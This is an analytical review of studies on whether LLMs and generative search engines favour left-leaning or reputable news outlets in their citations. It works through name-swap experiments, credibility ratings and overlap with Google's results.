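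Minici and colleagues found that chatbots drew on fewer outlets per topic than Google News, while Zhang and colleagues found that generative engines reach many domains that Google and Bing miss. Both findings can be true because Minici and colleagues counted one chatbot at a time, while Zhang and colleagues pooled six engines.

The number of outlets that generative engines cite between them depends on how much their citations overlap, as well as on how many outlets each engine cites. Suppose Google lists 20 outlets on a topic over a week, and four generative engines cite ten each. If no two engines cite the same outlet, they cite 40 in total, twice as many as Google lists, and at least 20 of those are outlets Google did not list. If all four cite the same ten, the total is only ten.

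In *Answer Bubbles*, each of the three generative systems cited fewer domains than Google's 26,891. Their combined total lies somewhere between 22,562, if Perplexity's list contained all the domains in the other two, and 44,447, if the three lists had no domains in common. In Li and Sinnamon's audit, Perplexity and Bing Chat cited mostly different domains, which suggests that engines can differ enough for the combined total to grow quickly as engines are added.

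Someone who uses one engine usually sees fewer outlets with generative search, because an answer with four citations replaces a page with ten links. But more publishers may reach readers overall, since several more systems might cite a small site that Google never ranks highly. If people use different engines, the public as a whole may see more outlets but have fewer in common.

An engine can cite fewer sites and still spread its citations more evenly. In the study by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cited about half as many sites as appeared on the matching first pages of Google results (7,466 compared with 15,383). Yet the five most common sites accounted for 20.0% of the overviews' citations and 47.0% of the first-page links. The many social media links on Google's first pages probably explain much of that gap. Zhang and colleagues found lower Gini indices for all six generative engines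 than for Google, but the differences were statistically significant only for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

### What low overlap does not prove

Low overlap has several possible causes, so it does not prove that a language model favors different sources from Google.

One possible reason the cited pages differ from Google's results is that the engine may have searched for something else. Generative engines rewrite the user's input into search queries, as *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) notes. The comparisons above used the original question, and Google might have returned the cited pages for the rewritten queries. Even trivial edits can change the results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's" lowered the rank-biased overlap between two sets of Google results from 0.86 to 0.74. For AI Overviews, it fell from 0.69 to 0.49.

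The engines may also search different indexes. In a sample of 100 queries, the same study found a rank-biased overlap of 0.14 between Google and Bing, lower than the overlap between Google's links and either its AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21). A generative engine that cited exactly Bing's top results would therefore overlap little with Google's, even if its language model played no part in choosing them.

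Results also vary from one run to the next. When the researchers sent the same query twice at the same time, the Jaccard similarity was 0.78 for Google's links, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. This random variation is too small to explain the similarity of 0.18 between overviews and Google's links. Results change much more over longer periods. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found an overlap of 45% for Google's links but only 18% for the pages in AI Overviews, about as low as the similarity between overviews and Google's same-day links in the other study. Researchers who collect the two sets of results weeks apart could mistake such changes for a difference between engines.

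Different sources do not always lead to very different answers. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main concepts in the results for each query. The generative engines covered between 71% and 78% of these concepts on average, and the titles and extracts in Google's top ten covered 78%. Google's links did better on ambiguous queries, where a single answer tends to settle on one meaning.

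Overlap is a particularly poor guide to political leaning. If an engine replaces a *Guardian* article with one from *The New York Times*, the overlap falls but the leaning may hardly change. Replacing just one of Google's ten links, a Reuters report, with a page from a highly partisan site moves the list to one side while the overlap stays high. To find out whether a model itself favours one side's outlets, researchers need to control which articles it can choose from.

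## Swapping outlet names on left- and right-leaning articles

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave five language models exactly two articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. All five cited the left-leaning outlet somewhat more often. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the text unchanged, citations shifted towards the articles that now had a left-leaning outlet's name. This is good evidence that a name alone can change what a model cites. The effect is modest, though, and for GPT-4o the text seems to have mattered more than the name.

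### 1,340 pairs of articles

For major news events, AllSides lists articles from the left, centre and right. Dai and colleagues collected its articles from 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen because most had training data that ended earlier. They dropped the centre articles and merged the other four AllSides classes into left and right. The resulting dataset had 2,680 passages from 169 outlets, averaging 89 words on each side.

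For each pair, GPT-4o then wrote a question that either passage could answer. One question was how many jobs the American economy added in December and what the unemployment rate was. The passages from CNN Business and Fox Business both give 216,000 jobs and 3.7%, so the answer is the same whichever one the model cites.

The researchers told the models to answer from the two passages alone and cite only one, although Qwen2.5-7B sometimes cited both. They ran each question twice, reversing the order of the passages the second time, because models can favour a passage based on its position. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

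A model might also cite left-leaning articles more often because they answer the questions better. To check this, three people judged 50 of the pairs. They found 92% of the left-leaning passages and 94% of the right-leaning ones relevant. They rated the two passages equally relevant in 94% of the pairs, the right-leaning one more relevant in 4%, and the left-leaning one more relevant in 2%. Six retrieval algorithms also scored the two sides as almost equally similar to the questions.

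These checks make a large imbalance unlikely, but they could easily miss a small one, since 2% of 50 pairs is a single pair. A slight difference in relevance could therefore explain part of the overall lean, but not a change that appears when only the names are swapped.

### The Citation Preference Index

Dai and colleagues measure the lean with the Citation Preference Index (CPI):

CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

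The index runs from −100 (only right-leaning citations) to +100 (only left-leaning ones). The last two columns below are calculated from the index.

| Model | CPI | Left-leaning share of citations | Left citations per right citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 53.4% | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 54.6% | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.69 | 53.3% | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 52.5% | 1.10 |
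| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64 | 55.3% | 1.24 |

Qwen2.5-14B's gap of 10.64 percentage points means that, of every 100 citations, 55.3 went to left-leaning outlets and 44.7 to right-leaning ones. The model therefore cited left-leaning outlets 24% more often (55.3/44.7 = 1.24). The paper describes it as "10.64% more likely" to cite them, which confuses a gap in percentage points with a ratio.

The largest of these preferences, a ratio of 1.24, seems far too small to explain the imbalance in Yang's data, where OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets 48 times as often as right-leaning ones. The two studies define "left" differently, but most of that imbalance probably came from the questions, the available articles or retrieval.

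All five scores are significantly above zero in the paper's tests, but these tests measure only how much results varied across five runs on the same questions. Other news events might have given somewhat different scores. In the worst case, a model chooses the same article every time it sees a question, so the experiment amounts to 1,340 votes with a margin of error of about 5.4 points. Four of the models' scores would still be clearly above zero, but Qwen2.5-7B's would not.

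### Names shown, removed and swapped

Dai and colleagues reran the experiment without the outlets' names, and then with the names swapped within each pair, to separate the effect of the name from that of the text.

In the paper's sample answers to the jobs question, GPT-4o cited the CNN Business passage when the outlet names were correct. It cited the Fox Business passage when no names were given, and again when that passage was labeled CNN Business. GPT-4o-mini cited the Fox Business passage all three times. One question is weak evidence, but these choices are what one would expect if GPT-4o follows the outlet name and GPT-4o-mini follows the text.

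In the swapped condition, "left" still refers to the article that originally came from a left-leaning outlet. If the text adds *t* points to the CPI and the name adds *n*, the CPI should be *t* + *n* with the correct names, *t* without names and *t* − *n* with swapped names. All three scores would be equal if only the text mattered. If only the name mattered, a score of +10 with the correct names would fall to zero without names and to −10 with swapped names.

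The last two columns below are estimates from the first and third scores. Half their difference gives *n*, and half their sum gives *t*.

| Model | Correct names | No names | Swapped names | Name effect (*n*) | Text effect (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
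| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Swapping the outlet names lowered every model's CPI by 6.5 to 13.9 points. Differences in relevance or writing quality cannot explain the drop, because each model received the same passages both times.

Dai and colleagues' conclusion that swapping the names "nearly fully reverses" the bias fits Llama-3.1-8B, and perhaps the two Qwen models, but not the OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini's score fell only to about zero. GPT-4o still cited the originally left-leaning articles more often after the swap, and the estimated effect of the text on its citations was almost twice that of the outlet name. The paper's title, which says that the source matters more than the content, is therefore too strong for GPT-4o.

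The text effect may have causes other than a preference for left-leaning arguments. The left-leaning passages may have answered the questions slightly better, or GPT-4o may have worded the questions a little closer to them. GPT-4o has the largest text effect of the five models, as one would expect if a model tends to choose the passage that most closely matches its own question. Nobody has tested this, but repeating the experiment with human-written questions would help.

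Dai and colleagues also report that larger models lean further left, and suggest this is because they are better at recognising outlets. The Qwen models fit this explanation, since the name effect rises from 3.9 to 7.0 with size. But GPT-4o has a slightly smaller name effect than GPT-4o-mini, so its higher CPI seems to come from the text. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) gives more support for the link with size. When models judged an article's politics under different outlet names, the names had more influence on larger Qwen and Llama models, though GPT-4.1 mini was more affected than the full GPT-4.1.

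### Questions with a political slant

Because real users do not always ask neutral questions, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write two more sets of questions, one based only on the left-leaning passages and the other only on the right-leaning ones.

The passage a question was written from affected the citations much more than the outlet names did. With the correct names, Qwen2.5-14B scored 28.5 on questions from left-leaning passages and −21.5 on questions from right-leaning ones, a gap of 50 points. Swapping the names on neutral questions moved its score by 13.9 points. For every model, the gap between the two sets of questions was at least three times the effect of a swap. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a question written from one passage will usually fit that passage better.

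The paper reports that the names had the same influence on slanted questions as on neutral ones. The name effects below, calculated as before, support this for left-slanted questions but not for right-slanted ones. A positive number means the model favoured left-leaning names.

| Model | Left-slanted questions | Neutral questions | Right-slanted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.2 | 3.8 | −1.6 |
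| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 5.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.7 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

On right-slanted questions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B favoured the articles with right-leaning outlet names. These models may partly match the outlet to the slant of the question. The figure for Qwen2.5-14B is less meaningful, because adding names made it cite right-leaning articles more often whether the names were correct or swapped. These results suggest that not every model has a fixed preference for left-leaning names.

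### Recognising an outlet's politics

A model can favour an outlet for its politics only if it can identify those politics. Dai and colleagues therefore asked the models to label articles as left or right from the text alone, from the outlet's name alone, and from both together. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Text only | Text and name | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 79.1% | 97.7% |
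| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 68.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4% | 60.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 72.1% | 92.9% |

The researchers conclude that models have difficulty detecting political bias in an article but identify the politics of outlets almost perfectly. The second claim is mostly sound, although Qwen2.5-7B labelled more than a third of the left-leaning outlets as right-leaning.

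The first half is harder to accept because the test is partly circular. The "correct" answer for each article depends on the outlet's rating, so the outlet's name nearly determines the answer. A model that had seen AllSides ratings in training could score close to 100% without understanding anything about politics. The article's text, however, may contain no sign of the answer. For example, the jobs reports from CNN Business and Fox Business are almost identical, but a model has to label one left and the other right.

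In another of the paper's examples, four of the five models labelled a *Washington Examiner* passage as left. The passage described growing pressure on Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, including criticism from within his own war cabinet. The label counted as an error because the outlet leans right, but many people who saw only the text might have given the same answer. A fairer test would compare the models with people who rated each article without knowing its source.

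A model can also identify an outlet's politics without citing the outlet for that reason. GPT-4o identified the outlets best but had the smallest name effect on neutral questions, while Qwen2.5-14B identified them less well and had the largest. A model might classify *Vox* as left-leaning but cite it because it rates *Vox* as reliable. Swapping names cannot separate the two reasons, because the outlets differ in reputation as well as politics.

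### Six retrieval algorithms

Dai and colleagues gave the same pairs to six retrieval algorithms to see whether the lean was specific to language models that write answers. One, BM25, scores a passage by how often it contains the question's words, giving rare words more weight. The other five are neural networks that convert the question and the passage into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. These algorithms don't cite anything, so their CPI depends on which passage they rank higher.

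With the correct names, the six algorithms scored between −2.84 and 1.64. A score of −2.84 means the algorithm ranked the right-leaning passage higher in 689 pairs and the left-leaning one higher in 651. An algorithm with no preference would score between about −5.4 and 5.4 in 95% of such experiments, so none of the six shows a clear lean. Swapping the names changed their scores by at most 1.6 points, compared with at least 6.5 for the language models.

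The algorithms in this comparison are openly available research tools, not commercial search engines, though the paper presents them as traditional search. Google and Bing also use signals other than how closely a page matches the question, such as links from other sites, and these may favour well-known outlets. The comparison is therefore good evidence that matching text to a question need not produce a political lean like the models'. It cannot show that generative search engines lean further left than Google, whose news results were slightly left of zero in earlier audits.

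### Asking for neutrality

Dai and colleagues tested two ways of telling the model to be fair, and in nearly all cases both made the left lean stronger. The first was to tell it to give an answer and citations that were "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". The second was to tell it to do the same, but only after analysing the possible political bias of each passage.

The reason is unclear. Neither instruction defined neutrality as citing both sides equally often, so a model that rates left-leaning outlets as more reliable might treat citing them as the unbiased choice. The second instruction also draws attention to the outlets' politics, which could give the names more influence.

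A more explicit request may not work either. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) found that telling models not to favour any particular news source had little effect on which articles they selected. But Park and Kim report reducing the influence of outlet names on models' political labels by using a program to search for better instructions. Their task was different, but the result suggests that prompting could still work even though a few hand-written sentences did not.

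Models also respond strongly when a prompt mentions a specific outlet. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a note saying that the user liked a certain right-leaning outlet made that outlet 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three citations. For left-leaning outlets, the increase was 33 points. So the models could change which outlets they cited when given a clear preference, which a general request for fairness does not provide.

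Removing the outlets' names worked more reliably than asking for neutrality, reducing the CPI to between 1.2 and 5.1. Dai and colleagues nevertheless advise against it, because names help a model tell reputable journalism from unverified material. Without them, it might cite misinformation or text planted to manipulate it. Models do seem to use names this way. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when sources disagree about a fact, models tend to favor the more popular source.

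The experiment could not measure this drawback, because it used only articles that AllSides selected from outlets it rates. On the open web, where Allaham and Diakopoulos found many AI-generated pages among the citations, the drawback could be serious. A possible compromise, which Dai and colleagues did not test, is to filter out unreliable sites first, hide the outlet names while the model chooses among the remaining pages, and restore the names in the finished answer.

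They also point out that publishers could gain more citations by putting right-leaning articles under a left-leaning outlet's name.

### From two passages to a real search engine

A real generative search engine could answer the jobs question by citing both CNN Business and Fox Business, but the experiment forced a choice between two nearly equal passages. Even a very slight preference could therefore decide which one was cited. This makes the experiment good at detecting a preference, but a poor guide to how much that preference matters in practice.

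When an answer has more than one citation, their order also matters, since readers are more likely to notice the first. Dai and colleagues propose a version of the CPI that accounts for this, for example by giving the first citation a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. An answer that cites a left-leaning outlet followed by two right-leaning ones has an ordinary CPI of −33. With the weights, the left-leaning total is 1 and the right-leaning total is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, so the CPI is +9. They did not need this version in their experiment, where answers normally had one citation.

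The short passages may have made the outlet names matter more than they would in a real search. Eighty-nine words often cover only the basic facts of an event, while a full article has room for arguments, quotations and detail that could make one source more useful than the other.

The results may not apply to other countries either, since all the articles were in English and the ratings reflect American politics. The experiment also leaves out centrist outlets, which received most of the news citations in Yang's data, so it cannot show whether a model would prefer a left-leaning outlet to a news agency.

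### Evidence from newer models

Newer systems have replaced all five models, and nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the name swap on models released in 2026. The closest experiment, in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested three GPT and three Claude models in October 2026. For each of five questions about the American midterm elections, the models could choose from three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning articles, plus one containing a false or unsupported claim.

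When given no information about the user, all six models leaned left in their first three citations. The study subtracts the number of left-leaning citations from the number of right-leaning ones and divides by the total number of citations, so a negative score means a left lean. Average scores ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among three citations. These scores are not directly comparable with the CPI, because the total includes centrist articles.

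This is good evidence that a balanced set of search results doesn't guarantee balanced citations, even with recent models, but much weaker evidence that outlet names cause the lean. The articles on each question did not have to report the same event, so the left-leaning ones may have been more useful. For the question about election fraud, for instance, the choices included the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, and *American Thinker*, a conservative opinion site. With only five questions, a few such differences could have a large effect. Removing or swapping the names in the same set of articles would show how much of the lean comes from the names.

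A left lean in citations also doesn't mean the answer leans left. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article from AllSides for each of 1,907 questions. They measured how many slanted facts from each article appeared in the answer, rather than counting citations. A slanted fact may be true, but including it could sway the reader, as when a report on a candidate mentions an old scandal.

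They found no consistent tilt to the left. When they compared eight models on 500 of the questions, seven repeated a larger share of the slanted facts from right-leaning articles than from left-leaning ones. Two of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had cited left-leaning outlets more often in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Here, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 46% of the slanted facts from the right and 41% from the left, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated 56% and 46%. Most of the gaps between right and left are uncertain, because each percentage has a margin of error of five or six points and because a program decided which facts were slanted, with judgements that agreed only moderately with people's.

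The direction can also vary between tasks. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested news summaries by giving models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles. Between 50% and 56% of the summaries from Llama-3 models leaned right, compared with an expected third for a balanced model. Smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while the largest leaned centre-right.

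## Source preferences when the text stays the same

A model that responds to outlet names may favour one political side, or it may favour outlets that its training text describes as reliable. Many users would want a search engine to favour reliable outlets, but far fewer would want it to favour one political side. Experiments suggest that reputation explains much of the preference in some models, while others still favour the left after researchers control for each outlet's reliability.

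### Twelve models and sixty outlets

Khan and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them small, from six companies. Their main set of news outlets had 20 each from the left, centre and right. They measured each model's source preferences in two ways.

In the direct test, the model saw only two outlet names and ranked them by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it played a news editor who was shown two short articles on the same topic, each labelled with an outlet, and chose one to publish. ChatGPT wrote the 25 pairs of articles, on topics such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. The paper calls the paired texts "semantically identical", but their headlines and wording differed, so a model could have preferred one for its writing. Combining the choices across many pairings should remove most of that effect.

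An outlet's preference percentage is the number of times the model chose it, divided by the number of comparisons that included it. Suppose an outlet is compared 50 times with each of two others, and the model chooses it 40 times over the first and 30 times over the second. Its preference percentage is 70/100, or 70%. The average over all outlets is always 50%, because the model chooses one of the two outlets in every comparison.

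The standard deviation of the outlets' scores shows how strong a model's preferences are. If names made no difference, every outlet would score about 50% and the standard deviation would be close to zero. With 60 outlets, its maximum is about 29 percentage points, which occurs when a model ranks the outlets in a strict order and always chooses the higher-ranked one.

| Model | Spread in the direct test | Spread in the indirect test |
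|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Most models showed close to the maximum preference in the direct test, but much weaker preferences when they had articles to read. Part of this gap exists because the researchers used a setting that removes randomness from the answers. With that setting, a model that very slightly prefers Reuters to the BBC may choose Reuters every time it sees the two names alone. When there are articles to compare, the text can outweigh a slight preference.

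The order of the outlets is therefore a better guide to whether stated preferences match actual choices. Khan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the direct and indirect results varied widely between models and between kinds of source. In one variation that replaced names with follower counts on X, GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose between articles. Asking a chatbot which outlets it considers best thus does not reliably predict which ones it will cite.

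Models from different companies tended to rank outlets in a similar order when their preferences were strong. Khan and colleagues think this may be because the models learned from much of the same web text. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the models favor outlets for their reputation or their politics, since they could have learned either preference from that text.

They also report that larger models have stronger preferences. When choosing between news articles, the Llama and Qwen models fit this pattern, and Microsoft's Phi models just about do. But GPT-4.1-Nano had stronger preferences than the larger GPT-4.1-Mini, and Ministral-8B (16.9) had stronger ones than the larger Mistral-Nemo. Later training also seems to matter. DeepSeek-Llama had a spread of 4.1 in the indirect test and Llama-3.1-8B had a spread of 19.0, though both started from the same base model.

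The best evidence in these experiments that models can respond to a source's reputation comes from academic journals, which have no obvious place on a left-right scale. The models' preferences among journals depended on the subject. When they chose papers for a university reading list, they selected those labelled *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, but only 19% of the time if it was computer vision. Models may still respond to politics when the source is a newspaper.

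To find where the models' news preferences came from, Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text and counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the models learned outlets' reputations from their training text, because the count does not separate documents that praise an outlet's standards from those that attack them.

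### Choosing one of three articles

The same researchers then used real news articles from AllSides about 3,855 events, with one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right for each event. They again had the model act as an editor and choose the article that best met journalistic standards.

Each model made these choices under six conditions. The first omitted the outlets' names, and the second included them. The third added an instruction to ignore preconceived notions about news sources and focus on the quality of the article. In the other three, the researchers swapped names between left and right outlets, left and centre outlets, or centre and right outlets.

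Adding outlet names changed the models' choices substantially. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and chose right-leaning articles much more often when those articles carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Khan and colleagues write that source preferences "further enhanced" a skew against right-leaning articles, which implies that the text also contributed. The smaller models in several families chose more evenly among the three sides.

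The instruction to ignore the source had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for the left and centre. The requests for neutrality that Dai and colleagues tried had similar results.

Khan and colleagues conclude that source preferences have a predictable and dominant influence on which stories a model selects. The experiment supports a large influence, but it does not show that the model chose sources for political reasons. The researchers asked the model to apply journalistic standards, and an outlet's record is relevant to those, especially since the model could not check the articles' facts. The outlets in the main set also differ in more than politics. Those on the left include the Associated Press, NPR and Bloomberg, and those on the right include Breitbart News, *The Epoch Times* and Newsmax. An editor with no political preference might well choose the first three more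 often.

Centrist outlets also did well, which reputation explains somewhat better than a preference for the left does. A model that simply preferred the left should rank centrist outlets clearly below left-leaning ones.

### Statements with a named author

Names can also affect a model's judgement for a reason other than politics or reputation. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral. Each model rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model.

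When no author was named, the models' average ratings of how much they agreed with the statements were above 90%. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, describes this as agreement between the models' evaluations, but the ratings don't measure how often the models agreed with each other. High ratings are also less surprising because the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written. The models might disagree more about articles by human columnists with strong opinions.

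Most of the average changes were small when the models were told a statement's source. Attributing a statement to an AI model lowered the average rating by less than one point for three models and raised it by 0.6 points for o3-mini. The press release also says that agreement fell substantially, and sometimes disappeared, but that happened only for some statements.

The large changes came when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's average rating fell by 6.2 points over all topics and by about 24 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points on international politics was not statistically significant.

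Germani and Spitale argue that the models were checking whether a statement matched the views they expected of its author, and two examples support this. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because it did not fit the American system. This is a crude stereotype, since plenty of Americans support universal healthcare.

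This experiment attributed text to people and AI models, not news outlets, but a model might treat an outlet the same way. When Park and Kim asked Llama-3.3-70B to summarize an article presented under various outlets' names, it sometimes added a note that the article's stance did not match the outlet.

Such mismatches could affect name-swapping experiments. In the two-article test by Dai and colleagues, both articles had the wrong name after a swap, so any penalty for a mismatch should roughly cancel out. In the three-article test by Khan and colleagues, one article always kept its own name. A model that penalises mismatches would favour that article, regardless of the outlet's politics or reputation.

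### Ten outlets to choose from

A fact-checking experiment seems at first to give stronger evidence of a political preference. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets and asked them to support or refute 12 statements about American politics. Four outlets were on the left (*The New York Times*, CNN, *The Washington Post* and MSNBC), three in the centre (the Associated Press, the BBC and *The Economist*) and three on the right (Fox News, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Examiner*). They told each model whether the statement was true, asked for evidence with headlines from the listed outlets, and then asked for a persuasive summary. They ran each statement 160 times, which gave 1,920 answers per model.

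Most citations to the ten listed outlets went to *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and very few went to the three outlets on the right. The pattern was clear for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much less clear for Gemini 1.5 Flash, because 99.4% of its answers named none of the ten outlets, compared with 62.5% of Claude's and 24.9% of GPT-4o-mini's. Some of the answers that named none of the ten cited other sources, such as Reuters or the Pew Research Center, and others cited nothing.

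The models produced the headlines from memory and invented most of them. The researchers' news search found nothing similar for 3,990 of GPT-4o-mini's 4,096 headlines, 1,795 of Claude's 1,805, and 322 of Gemini's 344. The experiment therefore measures which outlet names a model attaches to a rebuttal, not which articles it selects, and provides little evidence about engines that retrieve real pages.

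The choice of statements could also have favoured left-leaning outlets. Two thirds of the statements were false, including a claim that 20 to 30 million people are in the United States illegally. If left-leaning outlets had published more rebuttals of such claims, a model with no political preference would still name those outlets more often. A test with equal numbers of false claims popular on each side would help show whether this happened.

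### How models rate an outlet's credibility

If reputation explains the preferences, models must have learned something about how reliable outlets are. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested this, most thoroughly in its final version from February 2025. Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the domain names of 7,523 news sites. The models rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if they did not know it. The researchers compared these scores with a set of expert ratings that combines six sources, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

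On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts, with a range from 0.45 to 0.55. The models' credibility ratings were therefore similar to each other but matched the experts' ratings only moderately. Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise the descriptions of an outlet in their training data, which would explain why they agree with each other. If so, their ratings reflect an outlet's reputation on the web more than its record of accuracy.

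Some ratings were mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Among models from the same company, smaller ones made more such errors, while larger ones more often declined to rate a site. The models also had less information about unpopular sites, which could put small outlets at a disadvantage regardless of their politics.

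To test for political bias, the researchers took 2,683 outlets with known audiences and subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning outlet 0.8 where the experts give 0.7, and a right-leaning outlet 0.5 where the experts give 0.6. The differences are +0.1 and −0.1, so the model favours the left more than reliability justifies. Subtracting is necessary because the left-leaning outlets in the data tend to have higher expert ratings.

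Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning outlets significantly higher than expected compared with right-leaning ones. According to the abstract, all nine did, but the results for GPT-4 and o1-mini were not significant. The paper reports the bias for all nine models as *t*-statistics, which measure how clearly two groups differ. Because *t*-statistics grow with the number of outlets, even a small bias can produce a large one when there are more than 2,600 outlets. These results are therefore better evidence that a bias exists than that it is large.

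Yang and Menczer then told the models to identify as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican. All nine favoured right-leaning outlets as Republicans, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones as Democrats. Five showed no significant bias as independents, while the other four leaned left, though less than they did as Democrats. The models' ratings matched the experts' more closely in the independent role than by default, and least closely in the Republican role.

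These results complicate the reputation account. One sentence about political identity can change a model's rating of an outlet, so the rating is not a fixed estimate of the outlet's accuracy. The training data presumably include what both Democrats and Republicans say about each outlet. If the model's default rating draws more on one group's opinions, the reputation it has learned can itself lean politically.

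The role applied to the model, not the user, so this does not conflict with the finding by Minici and colleagues that describing a reader as left-wing or right-wing barely changed which articles chatbots listed.

### Separating politics from reputation

The two explanations make the same prediction whenever the left-leaning outlet is also the more reliable one, so only other cases can distinguish them.

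| Choice between | Prediction if only reputation matters | Prediction if only a left preference matters |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable left outlet and an unreliable right one | Left | Left |
| Two equally reliable outlets | No preference | Left |
| An unreliable left outlet and a reliable right one | Right | Left |

The experiments by Khan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues did not match outlets for reliability, so they combine all three cases. Yang and Menczer try to remove the difference in reliability by subtraction, but this works properly only if models and experts use the scale in the same way. Suppose experts give the average left-leaning outlet 0.8 and the average right-leaning one 0.6, and a model has no political bias but exaggerates differences in quality, giving 0.85 and 0.55. After subtraction, the model appears to favour the left. A model that understated differences in quality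 would appear to favour the right.

Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, came closer to separating the effect of an outlet's politics from that of its reliability. He told six models about plans that involved a news outlet, such as promoting it on social media, and recorded whether they responded with praise, criticism or neither. Each outlet had 16 prompts, half of them supportive and half hostile. He then used a regression to separate the two effects, with politics and reliability ratings from Ad Fontes Media, an American company whose analysts score news sources.

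Before this adjustment, the models seemed to be biased against right-leaning outlets. Afterwards, the results differed by model.

| Model | Significant effect of reliability | Significant lean to the left | Effect of reliability on praise, relative to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | No | 9.4 times |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Borderline | No | 7.5 times |
| Mixtral-8x22B | No | No | 5.0 times |
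| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | Yes | 2.7 times |
| Llama-3-70B | Yes | Yes | 1.2 times |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | Yes | Yes | 1.2 times |

Peterson concludes that trustworthiness matters more than ideology. This is convincing for GPT-3.5-turbo and fairly convincing for Gemini, whose political lean disappeared when he used AllSides ratings of the outlets' politics instead. For Llama and Qwen, politics mattered almost as much as reliability, and for Llama it mattered more when he used the AllSides ratings. The high ratios for Claude and Mixtral mean less, because neither factor had a clear effect on them. Claude gave a neutral response about two thirds of the time.

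These results roughly match the experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which outlet names affected a Qwen model and a Llama model most and two OpenAI models less. The model versions differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the balance between politics and reputation depends on the model.

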